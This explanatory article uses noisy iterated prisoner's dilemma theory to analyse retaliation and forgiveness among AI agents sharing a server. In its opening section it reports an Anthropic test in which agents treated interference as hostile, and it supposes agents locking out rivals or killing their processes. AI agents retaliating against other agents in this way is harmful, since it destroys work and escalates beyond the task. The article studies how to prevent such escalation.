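# Escalation among interacting AI agents when blame is uncertain

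## What is escalation, and what can an agent fail to know about a harm?

Escalation is retaliation that lasts longer, hits harder or involves more parties than the harm that provoked it. Anyone who answers help with help and harm with harm always risks escalation. That habit can keep two self-interested parties cooperating for a long time if each can tell what the other did, but often they cannot. Attribution uncertainty is doubt about whether a harm resulted from someone's act, who did it, whether they meant it, or how much effort or force they used.

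Suppose two software agents, programs that carry out tasks by issuing their own commands, are working on the same server. Agent A is rewriting a database module and agent B is clearing out old storage. A finds that forty of its files are gone. B may have deleted them to make room for its own job, or by accident, with a cleanup command that matched too many files. A third agent, C, can write to the same directory and may have deleted them instead, or the disk may have failed. A could restore the files from a backup, or it could lock B out of the directory. If B is innocent, the lockout will look to B like an unprovoked attack. In a similar test, according to Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026), the AI company Anthropic gave several agents incompatible orders for the same code without telling them about one another, and the agents took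 the resulting interference as deliberate.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theory reduces the server to a single choice that two players make in every round. Each player either cooperates (for example, by leaving the other's files alone) or defects, and neither sees the other's move before choosing. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hutter, 2023) calls the payoffs below conventional.

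| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

In a single round, defecting scores 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is the better choice whatever the other player does. But if both players defect for this reason, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than steady cooperation, because the average of 5 and 0 is 2.5.

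The repeated prisoner's dilemma is this game played many times by the same two players. Repetition matters because a defection now can reduce a player's later payoffs, and how much that matters to the player depends on the weight they give future rounds. The weight of the next round relative to the present one is δ, a number between 0 and 1, so a payoff two rounds away is multiplied by δ². δ can represent patience or the chance that there will be another round. If the game has a 1% chance of stopping after each round, δ is 0.99. The threat of later punishment fails if both players know which round is last. Nothing can punish a defection in that round, so both defect in it, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Hutter's matches run for 400 rounds, on the assumption that the players do not know the number beforehand.

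Tit-for-tat is the simplest strategy that makes use of the future. It cooperates in the first round and from then on copies the other player's last observed move. Suppose B plays tit-for-tat, A knows this, and both see every move correctly. Since B remembers only one move, A has just three plans worth comparing:

- Cooperate in every round, for a total of 3/(1 − δ).
- Defect in every round, which earns 5 once and 1 ever after, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ).
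- Defect and cooperate by turns, which earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − δ²).

Steady cooperation earns more than permanent defection when δ is above 1/2, and more than alternation when δ is above 2/3. At δ = 0.99, cooperation earns 300, permanent defection 104 and alternation about 251. A therefore does best by cooperating even if it is purely self-interested, so B doesn't need to trust A's good nature. Tit-for-tat won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, although a player who uses it can never outscore its opponent in a match.

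All of this depends on B observing A's moves correctly. B's punishment deters A because it follows only A's defections and stops as soon as A cooperates again. If B punishes a cooperative move, A's own rule requires it to retaliate. Hutter notes that a single such error ends cooperation between two tit-for-tat players, at least until another error occurs.

### Longer, stronger, wider

Writers on war tend to describe escalation in terms of force and scope. Ifri, a French institute for international relations, defines it as the tendency of warring parties to make their attacks more forceful or broader, to gain an advantage or avoid defeat. RAND (2008), an American research organisation, lists vertical, horizontal and political dimensions. In vertical escalation the fighting becomes more intense, and in horizontal escalation it spreads to new places or parties.

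On the server, retaliation grows stronger if A responds to the missing files by killing B's running processes and B then revokes A's credentials. It grows wider if A also locks out C as a precaution, or if B calls in other agents. Duration is a separate dimension, because a long conflict can do great damage even if the retaliation never gets stronger or wider. If A and B lock each other out for a hundred rounds, each gets 1 point a round instead of a possible 3 and so loses 200 points, compared with 3 points for a player who suffers one unanswered defection.

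In the plain repeated prisoner's dilemma, retaliation can grow longer but not stronger or wider, because every defection is the same size and there are only two players. Studying stronger retaliation requires a model with actions of different sizes, and studying wider retaliation requires one with at least three parties.

Ifri's definition also includes a motive, since the belligerents step up their attacks in order to win. But mistaken blame can cause attacks to grow even when neither side wants them to, and each may believe it is only retaliating in equal measure. HCSS, a centre for strategic studies in The Hague, defines escalation as a change in one state's behaviour that at least one other state perceives as crossing a threshold. By this definition, A cannot determine alone whether the lockout was an escalation. A may regard it as a routine precaution while B sees it as the start of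 hostilities, and B will respond based on its own view.

### Four doubts about one harm

An agent may not know whether anyone acted at all. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) study a defender who faces several possible attackers and sees only an unreliable signal of what happened. Two of the mistakes they define are false alarms, where the defender perceives an attack that did not happen, and detection failures, where the defender does not notice an attack that did.

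Their example of a false alarm comes from 2018, when the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired the intruders to simulate a Russian attack. Their example of detection failure is Stuxnet, a computer worm that made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility malfunction over more than a year. The Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or sabotage from within, and European security researchers eventually found the worm. Neither case fits its label exactly. Somebody did probe the database, though not as an enemy, and a victim who suspects domestic sabotage has noticed that an attack is possible but is looking in the wrong place. Real victims often have several of these doubts at once.

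**Who acted?** Misidentification occurs when the victim notices an attack but blames the wrong party. In 1998 the US Department of Defense discovered that intruders were taking sensitive data from military networks. The United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq at the time, and the attacks appeared to come from Abu Dhabi. Investigators first attributed them to Iraq, and Baliga and colleagues recount that the government even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. The investigators' prior suspicion of Iraq presumably contributed to the mistake, since the technical evidence identified only a location.

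An attacker can also deliberately cause misidentification. A false flag is an act disguised so that someone else is blamed. American authorities say that the Russian military agency GRU attacked computers during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang and routed the attack through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was convenient to blame because it was already suspected of other hacks. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, a more aggressive suspect emboldens the others.

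**Did the actor mean it?** A may have proof that B's command removed the forty files and still not know whether B meant to remove them. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) treats this as the central difficulty of a prisoner's dilemma in which players sometimes make a move other than the one they chose. Intent matters because a threat of retaliation can deter B from deleting files on purpose, but it can't prevent accidents, except that it might make B a little more careful. A single incident seldom shows whether B acted on purpose, but several can. If B's cleanup command goes wrong about once in a hundred sessions, one deletion in that many sessions is consistent with an accident, but five would be very unlikely if all were accidents.

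**How much effort or force was behind it?** Suppose A's job runs at half its usual speed while B is also using the processors. A can measure the slowdown but cannot directly see how much of it B caused and how much came from a backup that happened to start at the same time. Help raises the same problem. If B reviews A's code and returns two comments, B may have worked through every line and found little wrong, or it may have glanced at the first page. A player who tries to repay in proportion will repay too much or too little if it misjudges the effort or force. The standard game leaves out this problem because it offers only two moves.

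### Errors and signals

Theorists usually model these doubts as noise in the repeated game, and two kinds of noise need to be distinguished. An execution error occurs when a player does something other than what it intended and both players see the result. Hutter models this by giving every action a fixed probability of turning into its opposite, and tests strategies at probabilities from 0 to 10%. Even at 1% per move, the chance that at least one of the two players makes an error in a given round is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, which is one round in fifty. At 10% per move, it is 19%, or nearly one round in five.

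A perception error occurs when a player acts as intended but the other player records a different move. It is a false alarm if A records a defection when B cooperated, and a detection failure if A records cooperation when B defected. Misidentification cannot arise between two players who know they are alone, so it requires a game with more players.

Execution and perception errors differ in whether the two players can agree afterwards on what happened. Suppose B meant to cooperate but defected through an execution error. Both players record the defection, and B, which knows its own intention, can see why A retaliates. If A instead mistakes B's cooperation for defection, their records differ. A's record contains a defection by B, while B's contains only cooperation until A defects unprovoked. Each player has honestly recorded the other as defecting first. Apologising for one's own slips may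 help after an execution error, but it can't help after a perception error because neither player knows of anything to apologise for.

A public signal is evidence that all players see alike, such as an activity log that every agent on the server can read. A private signal is evidence that only one player sees, such as the output of A's own monitoring script. A public signal can still be wrong, since a shared log can list the wrong account and lead everyone to agree on something false. But when A acts on a public signal, B can look up what A is reacting to and decide whether to contest it or put up with the punishment. When A acts on a private signal, B has to guess whether a lockout is a reply, a mistake or a first strike, and A has to guess how B will interpret it.

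### What may be different about AI agents

These definitions apply whether the players are people, states or programs. The practical interest in programs is recent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that AI agents are taking on more work in shared codebases and markets, and argues that existing institutions rest on assumptions about oversight at human speed. Several features of such agents might reduce or increase the four doubts, though these effects are conjectures that need testing.

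Hutter mentions a principal, the person or firm on whose behalf agents act, who deploys many instances of the same strategy. Ten copies of one model may leave such similar traces that style of work no longer helps to identify a culprit. They may also share the same bias, so that if one reads an ambiguous deletion as hostile, the other nine would too. The resemblance could also help, because an agent that knows it is dealing with a copy of itself has some idea how that copy will respond to a conciliatory move.

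Shared accounts can make it unclear which agent acted. If A, B and C all log in under one service account, the log identifies only the account, and any of the three could have acted. Separate credentials for each agent would remove that doubt, and might give agents a better record of their conflicts than most people have of theirs.

The faster agents interact, the more can happen before anyone looks. Two agents that interact once a second, with the 1% error rate above, would go through about seventy spoiled rounds in an hour. A person who checks in hourly would find a long feud that started far back in the log. But fast agents could also ask a question before they retaliate, with almost no delay.

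Delegation makes it harder to tell who caused a harm and whether they intended it. One agent may hand part of its task to a second agent, which runs a script that a third wrote. If the script deletes A's files, the second agent may not have known what the script would do, and the first may not have known that A existed. A then has to decide which of them to treat as the other player.

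## What does one mistake do to two tit-for-tat players?

Suppose A and B, the two agents on the server, both play tit-for-tat and have left each other's files alone for three rounds. In round 4, A deletes some of B's files by mistake, and both agents see the deletion. In round 5, B copies that defection, while A copies B's cooperation from round 4. They switch roles in round 6, because A copies B's defection and B copies A's cooperation.

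The manual for Axelrod, a software library of strategies for this game, gives a sample match of this sort in *Include noise*. Below, C means cooperate and D means defect, and the payoffs are the usual 3, 0, 5 and 1.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays** | C | C | C | D | C | D | C | D | D | D |
| **B plays** | C | C | C | C | D | C | D | D | D | D |
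| **A gets** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **B gets** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two errors caused all of this. A's slip in round 4 started the alternation. In round 8, B should have cooperated because A had just done so, but B slipped too, and after that each player kept copying the other's defection. Both finish with 22 points instead of 30.

A different second error would have ended the feud. If A had mistakenly cooperated in round 8 instead of retaliating, both players would have cooperated from then on, until the next mistake. The alternation is equally likely to end in mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Mutual defection also lasts until someone errs, but if only one player errs, the other copies that single cooperation in the next round and the alternation resumes. Unless both players err in the same round, they always go through another period of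 alternation before they return to mutual cooperation.

A mistake does more damage when players take turns than when they move simultaneously. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, points out that a single accidental defection then leads straight to a run of punishment payoffs. A defects by mistake, B copies A, A copies B, and neither has a cooperative move left to copy. Each player gets 1 a round, rather than the average of 2.5 they would get by alternating between cooperation and defection. Agents on a server are probably closer to the turn-taking version, because they usually see what another agent has done before they act.

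Axelrod saw such an echo in his first tournament, although there it began with a program's design rather than a mistake. Joss played tit-for-tat except that it defected after about one in ten of its partner's cooperative moves. Against tit-for-tat, it made one of these unprovoked defections on move 6, and the two programs took turns defecting until Joss made another on move 25. Both then defected for the rest of the 200 moves. Joss finished with 241 points and tit-for-tat with 236, while steady cooperation would have given each 600.

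### The long-run average

Each player's move comes out as its opposite with probability e, independently from round to round. The rows below list what A and B have just done, and the columns give the probability of each outcome in the next round.

| Now (A, B) | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | (1 − e)² | e(1 − e) | e(1 − e) | e² |
| **CD** | e(1 − e) | e² | (1 − e)² | e(1 − e) |
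| **DC** | e(1 − e) | (1 − e)² | e² | e(1 − e) |
| **DD** | e² | e(1 − e) | e(1 − e) | (1 − e)² |

In the second row, A has cooperated and B has defected, so A now intends to defect and B to cooperate. If neither slips, the result is DC. If only A slips, they return to CC, and if only B slips, they move to DD.

Every row of the matrix adds up to 1, and so does every column, which is why the four outcomes are equally common in the long run. If they are equally likely in one round, the chance of CC in the next is a quarter of the sum of the CC column, which is 1/4, and the same holds for the other three outcomes. Only equal frequencies persist in this way, because a matrix like this has only one long-run distribution when errors can push the players from any outcome to any other, as El Seidy, Arafat and Taha (2013) note in *The Trembling Hand Approach to Automata in Iterated Games*.

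Each player thus cooperates in half of all rounds and earns (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 per round on average, the same as if both players chose each move by tossing a coin.

Without errors the average is 3, but any error rate e above zero, however small, eventually lowers it to 2.25. Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low noise levels.

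When a mistake starts a feud between two tit-for-tat players, only another mistake can end it. If the error rate e falls to a tenth of its former value, feuds start a tenth as often but last ten times as long, so the share of time the players spend feuding stays the same.

At e = 1%, the chance that at least one player slips in a given round is about 2%, so the alternation lasts about 50 rounds on average before the next slip. Half of those slips lead to mutual defection, which lasts about another 50 rounds and then leads back to alternation. Counting all such detours, the players take about 150 rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation after a first slip. They spend roughly 100 of those rounds alternating, each losing half a point per round, and 50 in mutual defection, each losing 2 points per round. Each player therefore loses about 150 points from one slip, whereas a victim who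 simply let it pass would lose 3. At e = 0.1%, slips are ten times rarer, but each player loses about 1,500 points from one.

Retaliating against a tit-for-tat partner also lowers the retaliator's own score. At e = 1%, a player who always meant to cooperate would average about 2.96 a round instead of 2.25. But players can't simply drop retaliation, because the same player would score almost nothing against a partner who defected on purpose.

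### Why short matches look safe

The size of e determines how fast the average falls. A's move in round 7 copies B's move in round 6, which copied A's move in round 5, and so on back to the start. The match therefore consists of two threads. One contains A's odd-numbered moves and B's even-numbered moves, and the other contains the rest. An error flips the thread it falls on, and the thread stays flipped until another error hits it. The match is at peace when both threads are cooperative, in alternation when only one is, and in mutual defection when neither is.

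A thread is cooperative when it has had an even number of errors. After n rounds, the probability of this is (1 + x)/2, where x = (1 − 2e)ⁿ, and the expected payoff in round n is 2.25 + x − x²/4. As n grows, x shrinks towards zero, faster for larger e.

| Round | Cooperation, e = 1% | Payoff, e = 1% | Cooperation, e = 0.1% | Payoff, e = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 2.90 | 99% | 2.99 |
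| 50 | 68% | 2.58 | 95% | 2.95 |
| 100 | 57% | 2.38 | 91% | 2.90 |
| 500 | 50% | 2.25 | 68% | 2.58 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 2.25 | 57% | 2.38 |
| 5,000 | 50% | 2.25 | 50% | 2.25 |

If two such agents play ten-round matches at an error rate of 1%, about four matches in five will contain no errors, and a tester might well conclude that the pair is stable. Over a thousand rounds, the same agents would cooperate only about half the time.

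The usual advice to lengthen the relationship strengthens the threat of retaliation, but it also gives mistaken retaliation more time to lower payoffs. Tit-for-tat deters a selfish partner only if δ, the weight of the next round, is above 2/3. At exactly 2/3, when a match lasts three rounds on average, a 1% error rate lowers the average payoff per round only from 3 to 2.97. At δ = 0.99, the threat is far stronger, but errors can accumulate over about a hundred rounds, and the total payoff falls from 300 to about 253, or about 2.53 per round.

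### Grim trigger

A grim trigger player cooperates until it sees one defection, then defects forever. This is a stronger threat than tit-for-tat because a partner who defects once can never get back to cooperation. The partner therefore can't take turns exploiting and being exploited, and grim trigger deters anyone whose δ is above 1/2.

With errors, the comparison reverses. Two grim-trigger players at e = 1% also play about 50 rounds on average before the first slip. The victim then defects for good, and the player who slipped responds by doing the same. No later error helps, because neither player responds to an accidental cooperation. Their long-run average payoff is about 1.03, barely above the payoff for permanent mutual defection. Hutter calls it "hopeless" to maintain cooperation with such a partner when noise is significant, whatever one does.

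Tit-for-tat seems forgiving by comparison, which probably explains why it still came first when Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misread each of the other's choices. The programs defected a good deal more in the rerun. Tit-for-tat fell into long echoes, as the theory predicts, but a second misreading often ended them, while many of the other entries stayed stuck. A tournament ranks a strategy only against the other entries, so tit-for-tat could win this one and still lose a large part of what two cooperators could have earned.

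*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) examines populations whose members can change strategy. When players used fixed rules that react only to the partner's last move, such as tit-for-tat, any error at all removed the advantage that repetition gives to cooperation. Fixed rules that also consider the player's own last move kept the advantage at low error rates and lost it at higher ones. Remembering its own move evidently helps a player, presumably because it can then treat a reply to its own defection differently from an unprovoked attack.

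Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar also found this problem in human participants. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, they report that noise lowered cooperation when a participant's partner followed strict tit-for-tat. Their everyday example of noise is an e-mail that goes unanswered because the network is down.

### When the error is in the record

The same alternation can start without a real deletion. Suppose A cooperates in round 3, but B's monitoring script reports a deletion. B defects in round 4, A defects in round 5, and the alternation continues. An observer who saw only the moves could not tell this match from one in which B had defected by mistake in round 4. El Seidy and colleagues confirm more generally that a given chance of misreading the partner's last move changes tit-for-tat's response probabilities exactly as an equal chance of misplaying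 one's own move does. The table of transitions and the average of 2.25 therefore hold for perception errors too.

Execution errors and perception errors are equivalent only for strategies like tit-for-tat. A player whose strategy is to always defect will sometimes cooperate because of an execution error, but perception errors don't affect its play because it ignores the other player's moves.

Both players know who started the defections after an execution error by B, but after a false alarm by B, each player's record shows the other defecting first. Later rounds can't resolve this disagreement, because each further defection copies the other player's previous move. This makes no difference to tit-for-tat, which remembers only one move, but it matters a great deal to any strategy that tries to work out who owes whom a concession.

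A missed defection can help two tit-for-tat players who are stuck alternating defections. If B overlooks one of A's defections, B cooperates when it would otherwise have retaliated, and the cycle ends. Better monitoring that eliminated missed defections but not false alarms would therefore make matters worse for the two players.

### What the model leaves out

The even split between cooperation and defection depends on errors being as likely to turn a defection into cooperation as the reverse. El Seidy and colleagues mention unequal rates as a possible extension. For tit-for-tat, if cooperation turns into defection with probability a, and defection into cooperation with probability b, the long-run share of cooperation is b/(a + b). With a at 1% and b at 0.1%, that share is 9%, and the average payoff is about 1.26. If b is zero, the players end in permanent mutual defection, just as two grim-trigger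 players would. A b well below a may be more realistic for the server, because a cleanup script can easily delete the wrong files, but an agent that has decided to lock another out will seldom fail to do so by accident.

The model also has no third parties and only one size of harm. A feud might die down if players could retaliate with a little less harm than they received, but the model doesn't allow that.

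Changing the strategy can shorten the feud. Molander found that some unconditional generosity repairs tit-for-tat without exposing the player to exploitation. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) adds two other remedies, contrition and the strategy Pavlov.

Finally, the players cannot talk. On a real server, A could tell B before round 5 that a script had misfired and that it was restoring the files. B might doubt the message because sending it would take A almost no effort. After a false alarm, A would have nothing to confess, but it could still ask B the reason for the lockout. The two agents would then find that their records differed about a single round.

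## Which forms of forgiveness stop the retaliation, and what do they cost?

A useful forgiveness rule must leave enough defections unpunished to end the cycle of retaliation, while still making deliberate defection unprofitable. Theorists have proposed several such rules, most simple enough to trace by hand. In the sequences below, A and B follow the same rule and have been cooperating. A then defects once by mistake, and neither makes another mistake.

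### Waiting for a second defection

Tit-for-two-tats, as Au and Nau define it, defects only after the other player defects twice in a row. B therefore ignores A's slip, and both cooperate in the next round. A has gained 2 points from the mistake and B has lost 3. If A slips twice in a row, B retaliates once, and A ignores that single defection. At an error rate of 1%, one player or the other slips twice in a row only about once in 5,000 rounds.

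A partner who knows the rule can exploit it by defecting every second round. B never sees two defections in a row, so it never retaliates. A's score alternates between 5 and 3, an average of 4, while B averages 1.5. On the server, an agent could do this by deleting B's files in every other session.

### Forgiving at random

Generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives an observed defection at random, with a fixed probability g. After A's slip, B forgives with probability g. If B retaliates instead, A forgives that with the same probability, and they continue taking turns until one of them forgives. With g = 1/3, a slip leads to two retaliations on average. Over the whole episode, A can expect to break even and B to lose 3 points, the same amount B would have lost by forgiving at once.

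The long-run share of cooperation, x, follows from one equation. A player sees cooperation with probability x, and then intends to cooperate. It sees a defection with probability 1 − x, and then intends to cooperate with probability g. Errors turn a fraction e of all intentions into their opposites, so

x = e + (1 − 2e)(x + (1 − x)g)

and solving for x gives

x = ((1 − 2e)g + e) / (1 − (1 − 2e)(1 − g)).

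The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives a more general formula for any two players who react only to each other's last move. The formula here is the case in which both players use the same g. When g = 0, it reduces to e/2e = 1/2, the even split of plain tit-for-tat.

| Forgiveness g | Cooperation, e = 0.1% | Cooperation, e = 1% | Cooperation, e = 10% | Payoff, e = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
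| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 2.25 |
| 10% | 99% | 92% | 64% | 2.91 |
| 1/3 | 99.7% | 97% | 79% | 2.97 |
| 1/2 | 99.8% | 98% | 83% | 2.98 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 10% of forgiveness. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves a related result for a broad family of cooperative rules that remember one round. If both players' rules leave some chance of cooperating after any defection, the players always end up in mutual cooperation once errors stop. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger can instead get stuck in mutual defection when they play each other. Any chance above zero is enough, but a tiny one makes the return to cooperation very slow.

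How generous can a player afford to be? Write T for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator (5), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for cooperating against a defector (0). The limit, which *Evolutionary games on graphs* traces to Molander and to stability analyses by the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, is

min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

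Each term rules out one way of exploiting the generous player. If A defects once and then goes back to cooperating, it gains T − R = 2 immediately, but B retaliates with probability 1 − g, and A then loses R − S = 3. A has no net gain as long as 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so g can be at most 1/3. If A defects in every round, it gets 5 when B forgives and 1 when B doesn't. Its average payoff stays below the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation as long as g is below 1/2. Both conditions must hold, so B can forgive at most one defection in three.

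This calculation assumes very patient players. An impatient player discounts the punishment because it arrives a round late, so the first term becomes 1 − (T − R)/(δ(R − S)). The limit is still about 33% at δ = 0.99, but it falls to 17% at δ = 0.8 and to zero at δ = 2/3. Below 2/3, even plain tit-for-tat fails to deter defection. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023) has the same expression, written as 1 − c/(δb), for a game in which a player gives up c to give the partner b. This limit holds if players compare strategies using everything they have earned. If they remember only part of it, generosity above one half cannot last, however valuable the help.

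The limit is also sensitive to T, the temptation to defect. B could forgive 80% of defections if T were 3.5, but only 17% if T were 5.5. An agent on a shared server may have little idea how much another agent gains by deleting its files, so it can't be sure how much forgiveness is safe.

Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 simulation illustrates how generosity might arise. *Evolutionary games on graphs* repeats it with 225 strategies that differ in how often they answer cooperation and defection with cooperation. Each strategy's share of the population grows with its score. Near-permanent defectors take over first by exploiting unconditional cooperators, then run out of cooperators to exploit. A small remnant of near tit-for-tat players, who do well with one another, displaces them. This strict reciprocity is needed to remove the defectors, but more generous versions then replace it one after another,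 forgiving 8%, 15%, 22% and 29% of defections, until the process stops at 36%, the simulated value closest to 1/3.

Generosity within the limit still loses points against a permanent defector. A player with g = 1/3 averages 2/3 of a point per round, whereas always defecting would earn it 1 point.

### Accepting the punishment

Contrite tit-for-tat ends a feud by having the culprit give way. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) describes it using each player's standing, an idea from the economist Robert Sugden. A player is in good standing after it cooperates, and it keeps its good standing if it defects against a partner in bad standing. Any other defection puts it in bad standing. The contrite player defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is not.

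A's slip puts A in bad standing. In the next round, B justifiably defects and A cooperates. Both are then in good standing and resume cooperation. A has earned 5 and then 0, and B has earned 0 and then 5, so each has only 1 point less than two rounds of mutual cooperation would have given them. A deliberate defector is treated the same way, and a permanent one earns 1 point per round. Sugden showed that, when execution errors are rare, no other strategy can invade a population of contrite players.

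The rule depends on both players agreeing about who was at fault. Suppose B cooperates in round 3 and A misreads the move as a defection.

| Round | A plays | B plays | According to A's record | According to B's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | C | B defects without cause | Both cooperate |
| 4 | D | C | A punishes B, who accepts it | A defects without cause |
| 5 | C | D | B defects without cause | B punishes A, who accepts it |
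| 6 | D | C | A punishes B, who accepts it | A defects without cause |
| 7 | C | D | B defects without cause | B punishes A, who accepts it |

Neither player is ever contrite, because neither has done anything wrong by its own account. Each sees a partner that accepts punishment and then attacks again. The average payoff falls to 2.5, the same as when two tit-for-tat players alternate, and the pattern lasts until another error interrupts it. A generous player would have escaped the pattern, because it forgives at random and doesn't need to know who was at fault.

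Contrition also needs a continuous record. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that no fixed number of remembered moves is enough to reconstruct the players' standings. In a long run of alternating defections, only the player who defected first is in bad standing, and if the log no longer includes that first defection, the remaining moves don't show who made it. An agent that starts a new session in the middle of a feud with only the recent log could not tell which player began it.

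An apology might serve the same purpose as contrition. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* simulates players who make commitments and sometimes break them by mistake. When the simulation varied how much players gave up to apologise, forgiveness was viable only if apologies were sincere. Unlike a mere message, contrite tit-for-tat always requires a similar sacrifice, because the culprit gives up 3 points by cooperating while its partner retaliates.

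### Reacting to results

Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift, does not depend on who was at fault. A player repeats its last move if it earned 5 or 3 and changes it if it earned 1 or 0. In effect, it cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. After A's slip, A has earned 5 and defects again, while B has earned 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch to cooperation, so the feud lasts two rounds.

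A false alarm leads to the same recovery. If A misreads B's cooperation as a defection, A switches to defecting, B defects in the next round, and both then return to cooperation. This works because both players see a round of mutual defection the same way, whatever they believe caused it.

Pavlov is vulnerable to a permanent defector because it keeps returning to cooperation. The defector alternates between earning 5 and 1, an average of 3, which is what it would earn by cooperating. With any discounting, always defecting earns more. Boerlijst and colleagues show that Pavlov can resist invasion only if T + δP is less than R + δR. With the usual payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1), that would require a discount factor δ above 1. Pavlov also exploits unconditional cooperators, since if it defects against one by accident, it earns 5 and keeps defecting.

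A stricter version, Prudent Pavlov, returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. It is stable when R + δR + δ²R > T + δP + δ²P, which holds for the usual payoffs whenever δ is above about 0.62. Prudent Pavlov recovers from both execution and perception errors, but each error now leads to three bad rounds.

| Rule used by both | Moves (A, B) from A's slip on | A's gain or loss | B's gain or loss | What a permanent defector earns | Best a partner can average |
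|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-two-tats | DC, CC | +2 | −3 | 1 | 4 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/3 | DC, then about two retaliations | 0 | −3 | 2.33 | 3 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | DC, CD, CC | −1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Pavlov | DC, DD, CC | 0 | −5 | 3 | 3 |
| Prudent Pavlov | DC, DD, DD, CC | −2 | −7 | 2.33 | 3 |

When two plain tit-for-tat players have an error rate of 1%, each loses about 37 points per slip in the long run (about 150 over a whole feud, which includes about four slips). Every rule in the table does much better than this when both players use it. Contrition looks best overall as long as players misplay moves but never misread them. If they do misread moves, generous tit-for-tat loses the fewest points of the rules here that a partner can't exploit.

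### Testing whether it was an accident

A player with a longer memory can check whether a defection fits its partner's usual behaviour. Au and Nau illustrate this with a story from the First World War that Axelrod quotes. A salvo landed during an informal truce, and a German soldier climbed onto the parapet to apologise and blame the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau think the British believed him because the German infantry had kept the peace until then.

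Their program, the Derived Belief Strategy or DBS, applies the same reasoning to moves. Au and Nau (2006), in *Accident or Intention*, set out how it works:

- DBS begins by assuming that its partner plays tit-for-tat. It then tracks how the partner responds to each of the four possible outcomes of a round.
- When the partner has responded to an outcome in the same way often enough, DBS treats that response as a rule.
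- If the partner breaks a rule, DBS counts a violation but carries on as if the rule still held.
- If the partner goes back to following the rule, DBS puts the violation down to error. If the violations continue past a threshold, DBS discards its old rules and learns the partner's behaviour afresh.

After A's slip, a DBS player therefore keeps cooperating and waits to see what A does next. It also treats a partner's brief retaliation as a possible accident, so its own slips are less likely to start a cycle of retaliation.

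A simple running average of the partner's moves would be less reliable, because two or three chance errors in a row could shift the average enough to end cooperation. Au and Nau calculate that at an error rate of 10%, a 200-round match has an 84% chance of containing two consecutive errors and a 16% chance of containing three.

Because DBS waits for more evidence, it loses a few points whenever its partner really has turned hostile. Au and Nau think the loss is worth accepting, since in their experience players find it hard to get out of mutual defection. A partner could presumably exploit the delay by defecting occasionally and cooperating long enough in between that each defection looks like an accident.

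Hutter limits this kind of exploitation with a statistical test. A player using his Longterm TFT counts how often its partner has defected after the player cooperated, and forgives as long as the count is within two standard deviations of the number expected from errors alone. At an error rate of 1%, a player that has cooperated 400 times expects 4 such defections and forgives up to 7. After 10,000 cooperative moves, it expects 100 and forgives up to 119. A cheat can therefore get away with 3 extra defections in the first 400 moves, but only about 19 in the first 10,000. The player needs to know the error rate, which it can estimate from how often its own moves come out wrong.

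A more serious problem arises when two copies of DBS play each other. DBS chooses its moves by predicting how its partner will respond, and the best response to a forgiving partner is to exploit it. Hutter describes how two such players each discover that the other is forgiving, start to defect, and then correctly conclude that the other is a defector. He fixes this in his own similar strategy by making it return to forgiveness whenever exploitation has earned less than forgiveness did. A firm that deployed many copies of one agent would have good reason to test for this, because an agent that does well against other programs can still do badly against its own copies.

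### Why the rankings change

Wu and Axelrod tested generous tit-for-tat, contrite tit-for-tat and Pavlov against the 63 entries from Axelrod's second tournament, with a 1% chance of error per move. *Effects of Noise on Cooperation in Harsh Environments*, by Gevers, describes the generous version as forgiving 10% of defections. The generous and contrite versions did well, and Pavlov did poorly. Wu and Axelrod conclude that generosity works best when the other players have not adapted to noise, and contrition when they have.

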